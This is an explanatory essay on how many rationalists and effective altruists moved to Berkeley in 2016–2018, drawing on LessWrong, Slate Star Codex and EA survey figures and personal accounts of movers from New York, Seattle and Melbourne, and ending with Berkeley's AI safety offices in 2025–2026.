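Earlier guesses were smaller than mingyuan's 400. Alexander spoke of a few hundred people in July 2017, a Berkeley resident used a figure of 200 in a 2018 example, and Raymond Arnold put Berkeley at about 300 in 2019. Mingyuan's 30 Berkeley houses alone account for 300 people, the same as Arnold's figure, and most of the remaining difference is people in San Francisco, so these figures don't show that the community doubled.

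### What the surveys measured

LessWrong surveyed its readers in most years, but few responded in 2017, midway through the Berkeley effort. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* lists turnouts from 166 people in 2009 to 3,083 in 2016. The next survey, in 2017, had about 300. The 2016 results included 1,298 people in the United States, 53.7% of those who gave a country, but did not break this group down by city.

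Even if the 2017 survey had asked respondents what city they lived in, it would not have given a reliable measure of how many people moved. If 24 of 300 respondents (8%) had said they lived in the Bay Area, sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere from about 5% to 11%. Turnout also dropped, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of readers.

Alexander's blog had far more survey respondents, about 5,500 in January 2017. An early questionnaire, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey*, asked readers whether they lived in the Bay Area, but the summary in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) has no figures by city. That March, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetup* (2017) listed how many readers in each city were interested in a meetup. There were 44 in Berkeley and 27 in Oakland, compared with 195 in New York, 144 in Boston, 121 in London and 100 in Chicago.

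By these figures, Berkeley and Oakland together had half as many interested readers as Boston. This is probably because people in Berkeley already had plenty of rationalist events to go to and less need of another, while many of the keen readers in other cities had no connection with the community beyond the blog.

A later list on Slate Star Codex gives Berkeley 70 readers, but this may not reflect rapid growth. The list used the previous year's data and left out Oakland, which Alexander seems to have combined with Berkeley. The survey drew 8,171 people in 2019, according to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019), about 50% more than in 2017, so it would probably have found more readers in Berkeley even if nobody had moved there.

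Only the surveys of effective altruists have a usable series for the Bay Area, though they cover a different, overlapping group. The 2017 survey had 1,837 respondents, down from 2,352 in 2015. Katie Gertsch's report on it ranked the Bay Area first among cities, barely ahead of London, and the gap had shrunk substantially since 2015. The 2018 survey had 2,607 valid respondents. Whetstone (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, reported that 234 of them (9%) lived in the Bay Area, 178 (7%) in London and 96 (4%) in New York. Among those who answered the location question, the Bay Area's share was about 10%.

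In 2020, 6.3% of respondents lived in the Bay Area and 5.6% in London, according to *EA Survey 2020*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the effective altruism movement. These figures do not show the Bay Area gaining a large lead over other places during the years of recruitment to Berkeley.

This is weaker evidence against a large migration than it looks, because the number of effective altruists in the Bay Area could have grown even as their share of the movement fell. If the surveys were representative, that number grew between 2018 and 2020 as long as the whole movement grew by more than 43%. But the surveys were not representative. They reached people who followed the movement's websites and mailing lists, and counted someone who had read one book the same as someone who ran an organization. By one later estimate, almost a third of highly engaged effective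 altruists lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge, compared with between 14.5% and 19.5% of all effective altruists.

The boundaries affect the ranking too. In the comments on the 2018 results, one reader objected that the Bay Area covers thousands of square miles and London about 600, and suggested either splitting up the Bay Area or grouping London with Oxford and Cambridge. Grouping the three cities gives a total of 269 people, more than the Bay Area. Another reader replied that many people commute from the East Bay into San Francisco. A third, an effective altruist from Oxford, added that getting from there to Cambridge takes three or four hours by public transport. These are reasonable grounds for treating the Bay Area as one place, but the surveys then provide no information about Berkeley in particular.

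None of the published results measures how many people moved. Rethink Priorities pointed out that the 2020 survey covered only where people currently lived, not their citizenship or birthplace. Measuring migration would have required questions about where people had lived a year or two earlier and why they moved.

### From residents to arrivals

A count of residents also includes people who didn't move to Berkeley for the community. mingyuan noted that Berkeley steadily gained new members because smart people were always coming to the area for technology jobs or to study at the university. Her count of 400 would include someone who came to work at Google and started attending meetups a year later. Because some members joined this way and others left, the number of people who moved for the community could be well below or above the growth in the total.

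Invented but plausible figures give an idea of the scale. If the community grew from 250 people at the start of 2016 to 350 at the end of 2018, and 10% of its members left each year, then about 90 people left and 190 joined. If a quarter of those who joined already lived in the Bay Area, about 140 people moved there. If the community instead grew from 300 to 350, and 5% left each year, then about 50 left and 100 joined. About 75 of them moved, again assuming a quarter were already local. Higher turnover would raise both estimates of how many moved, and nobody knows what the turnover was.

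CFAR's survey of its alumni is the only published count based on asking people why they moved. It implies about 66 moves by June 2017, some of them well before 2016. Jobs at AI safety organizations can account for only a small part of the total. MIRI hired a handful of researchers a year, some of whom already lived in the area, and the staff of 80,000 Hours arrived and left again within about three years.

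### The people who went

Alexander's return from Michigan in July 2017 is the best-known move of the period, but recruitment explains little of it. He had lived in the Bay Area before, and in his farewell post, *To The Great City!*, he wrote that he was going back to old friends. He had also been considering the move for years. In the same early survey where he asked readers whether they lived in the Bay Area, he asked whether they would want to be his patients if he set up a practice there "in a few years". He took a salaried job as a psychiatrist instead.

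The same summer, Arnold drove to Berkeley from New York, where he had been one of the local group's main organizers. He was drawn by the atmosphere he had noticed on visits. Others went for particular employers. Vaniver moved from Austin in October 2016 to work for MIRI, and mingyuan wrote that Oliver Habryka had first come to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there.

Groups of friends also left together or in quick succession, as in Melbourne. Evan Gaensbauer, the Vancouver organizer, had met several former members of the Melbourne community in Berkeley, and he considered it the strongest rationalist community outside the Bay Area until its core left. By his account, it had startups, effective altruist charities and shared houses. He reported that those who left had mixed feelings about going but thought they could do more about existential risk in California. Helen Toner told him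 she was uneasy that a whole generation had gone at once.

Gaensbauer had met these people "a few years" before he wrote in 2018, so at least part of the Melbourne exodus probably happened before 2016. He had the impression that Melbourne was doing well again, partly because its effective altruists had begun organizing separately. This is consistent with the 2018 EA Survey, in which Melbourne had 59 respondents, as many as Berlin and slightly more than Oxford.

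Seattle's losses fit the period better. Gaensbauer wrote that as money flowed into AI safety, the city's community lost at least half a dozen members in less than two years, including organizers and other veterans, and that the Rationality Reading Group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. In the comments, the group's founder disputed the claim about the meetings. They wrote that they had started the group in 2015 after a CFAR workshop and handed it over to capable people when they left Seattle in late 2016. As far as they knew, it had met every week since without a significant break.

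The founder agreed that people had left for Berkeley, but said that Seattle had several group houses and an active community, perhaps with quite different people. Gaensbauer replied that he had edited the post. Two people who disagreed about the consequences both reported the departures from Seattle, so these are fairly well attested, but the collapse of the community is not. The founder did not say where they themselves had gone.

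New York lost people over the longest period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was still there, wrote that most of the leading rationalists who had started in New York were now part of the Berkeley community, and that the New York group had collapsed for years because they left. The group had recovered, he wrote, but then two more vital members left and it almost lost its only meeting space. Mowshowitz was the most vocal critic of recruitment to Berkeley, and he gave no numbers. But the New York meetup's host, who was much less critical of Berkeley, also reported losing friends to it.

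### What they had in common

Many of the movers in these accounts had organized or held together a local group. Arnold had done so in New York, mingyuan had started a group in Chicago, and organizers were among those who left Seattle. Organizers feature so often partly because people notice when they leave, since the meetups may stop. Someone who had attended a few meetups elsewhere and then took a programming job in Oakland would not appear in these accounts, and there may have been many more people like that.

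Organizers probably were more likely to move, though. They knew people in Berkeley from reunions and workshops, their social lives depended more on the community than the average blog reader's did, and some must have been tired of organizing.

The surveys give ages for everyone who answered, not for the movers alone. The median age was 26 in the 2016 LessWrong survey and 28 in the 2018 EA Survey, while Alexander's readers averaged almost 31 in 2017. Movers were probably also mostly in their twenties and early thirties. The New York host quoted a person whose friends had moved away and who complained that the new members were about ten years younger. This person did not want to look after newcomers who would leave for Berkeley as soon as they became capable of anything, and wondered whether the past decade of friendships had been a waste.

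Programming was the most common occupation in the community as a whole. About 30% of those who gave a profession in the 2016 LessWrong survey did practical computer work, and such people could find well-paid jobs in the Bay Area outside rationalist organizations. Alexander was a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists can also earn a living almost anywhere. In the documented cases, people either had a job waiting or had skills that would get them one.

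### Those who could not go, or did not want to

For people outside the United States, the main obstacle was immigration law. Gaensbauer wrote that for many rationalists without a university degree or skills in high demand, getting a visa and health insurance was too difficult to be worth trying. He thought this was the main reason Vancouver had lost fewer people than American cities had.

Distance also made it harder to take part at all. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that effective altruists living outside the United States and Europe were the most likely to have little or no engagement, and it suggests that they may have had trouble getting to the activities that count as high engagement. As mingyuan pointed out, people in the European Union could move to Prague much more easily than to California. CFAR was running several workshops a year in Prague and had trained a group of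 Czech instructors.

Americans could move without a visa, but not all of them could afford to. One commenter on Gaensbauer's post, who had no computer science degree, found that work that paid pretty well in many cities did not pay enough for a decent life in Berkeley. mingyuan, discussing places the community might move to, thought that many people plan their finances years ahead and would not take a large pay cut to move. The same reasoning applied to a teacher or a nurse considering Berkeley.

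Others were happy where they were. Vancouver's rationalists opened two more shared houses within a few months in 2018, after Gaensbauer began advertising rooms in the group's online forum and polling members about what they wanted to do and when they were free. A member of the group in Portland, Oregon, which had about 20 regulars, later wrote that 200 would add little or nothing for them, and that 20 was enough for a few close friendships and a good range of opinions. They saw the appeal of a larger group for dating or professional contacts, but needed neither.

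### Those who left

People who left Berkeley are the hardest to count. In a 2019 survey, someone who moved there from Ohio in 2016 and went home in 2018 would look exactly like someone who had never moved. Anyone who left and also lost interest in the community would not have taken the survey.

A few people publicly explained their reasons for leaving. One reader of Alexander's announcement had left the Bay Area the month before, partly because of the commute between Berkeley and Silicon Valley. Another described two years of paying very high prices for poor housing two hours from work. Ben Hoffman wrote that he felt he needed to leave Berkeley, whether or not he had a community anywhere else, because he was frightened by what its culture had become. He was still taking part in the community when Gaensbauer wrote the following year. Some members went to New York, where one regular had married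 a woman from the Bay Area.

These complaints have the opposite bias from the stories in the workshop reports. People who left in anger had more reason to comment on a post about Berkeley than people who left because a partner found a job in Denver. Some people also left during the pandemic, when many more were free to work from elsewhere, but that was after the period when others were urging them to come.

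### From San Francisco to Berkeley

Some of Berkeley's growth came from San Francisco. In *PSA*, maia, who had lived in San Francisco and since left the Bay Area, wrote that the city had the same trouble keeping people as New York or Seattle, and if anything more, because people could move to Berkeley without changing jobs. People from elsewhere tended not to realize this until they arrived, since the Bay Area looked like one place from a distance, but a 45-minute train ride was enough to keep people from dropping in on each other. By 2020, the community had nearly four houses in Berkeley for every one in San Francisco, by mingyuan's count.

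Someone who moved to Berkeley from elsewhere in the Bay Area added to the Berkeley community but not to the Bay Area total. Anyone who counted newcomers at a Berkeley party would therefore have overestimated how many people were arriving from other regions.

Some people also left Berkeley. One person who replied to maia had lived in Berkeley, then Oakland, then San Francisco. Even in downtown Oakland they could no longer walk to their friends' houses, and in San Francisco they knew few of the newcomers, partly because they were older and had enough friends. Another had moved from Berkeley to San Francisco and liked it better. They thought Berkeley had more dedicated rationalists, but San Francisco had enough for a community of its own. The large AI companies were there too, with clever and ambitious employees who knew LessWrong. Both agreed that the community's center was across the bay from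 San Francisco. The second thought that almost everyone interesting had left the South Bay.

### Berkeley in 2025 and 2026

Gaensbauer noted in *Changes in Community Dynamics* that by 2022 the newcomers were mostly effective altruists. Many student organizers spent that summer in Berkeley. According to *say nay to the bay as the default*, they went largely because they expected everyone else to be there, which put any group that chose somewhere cheaper at a disadvantage.

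AI safety workers had also begun sharing offices. In the summer of 2022, about 140 people had access to one in central Berkeley run by the team behind LessWrong, though only about 40 used it in a given week. The team closed it the next year, after Habryka came to doubt that building up the community this way did good. He was thinking particularly of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major funder of effective altruism. The team later opened Lighthaven, the conference venue, where Alexander's readers were still meeting in June 2026.

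Berkeley has other shared offices for AI safety. Constellation houses several organizations and takes visiting fellows, and FAR Labs accepts short-term visitors and long-term members. MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, has held sessions at Lighthaven. MIRI still prefers some of its new staff to work in Berkeley, and CFAR is running workshops in the region again. A newcomer in 2026 can find a desk, a course and a large public meetup within a small area, which wasn't possible in 2016.

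It is uncertain how much of this goes back to the people who moved between 2016 and 2018. One direct connection is that people who had moved to the Bay Area revived LessWrong, which led to the team that now runs Lighthaven. But OpenAI, Anthropic and much of the money are also in the region, so people who wanted to influence those companies would have had good reason to set up nearby even if no rationalists had moved to Berkeley.

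Nobody seems to have repeated mingyuan's count of houses since 2020. Surveys of effective altruists suggest that the movement as a whole has not moved to the Bay Area. According to *EA Survey 2024*, the Bay Area's share of respondents has been lower in recent surveys than in the early ones, while London's has not fallen and Washington's has been rising, perhaps because more people now work on policy.
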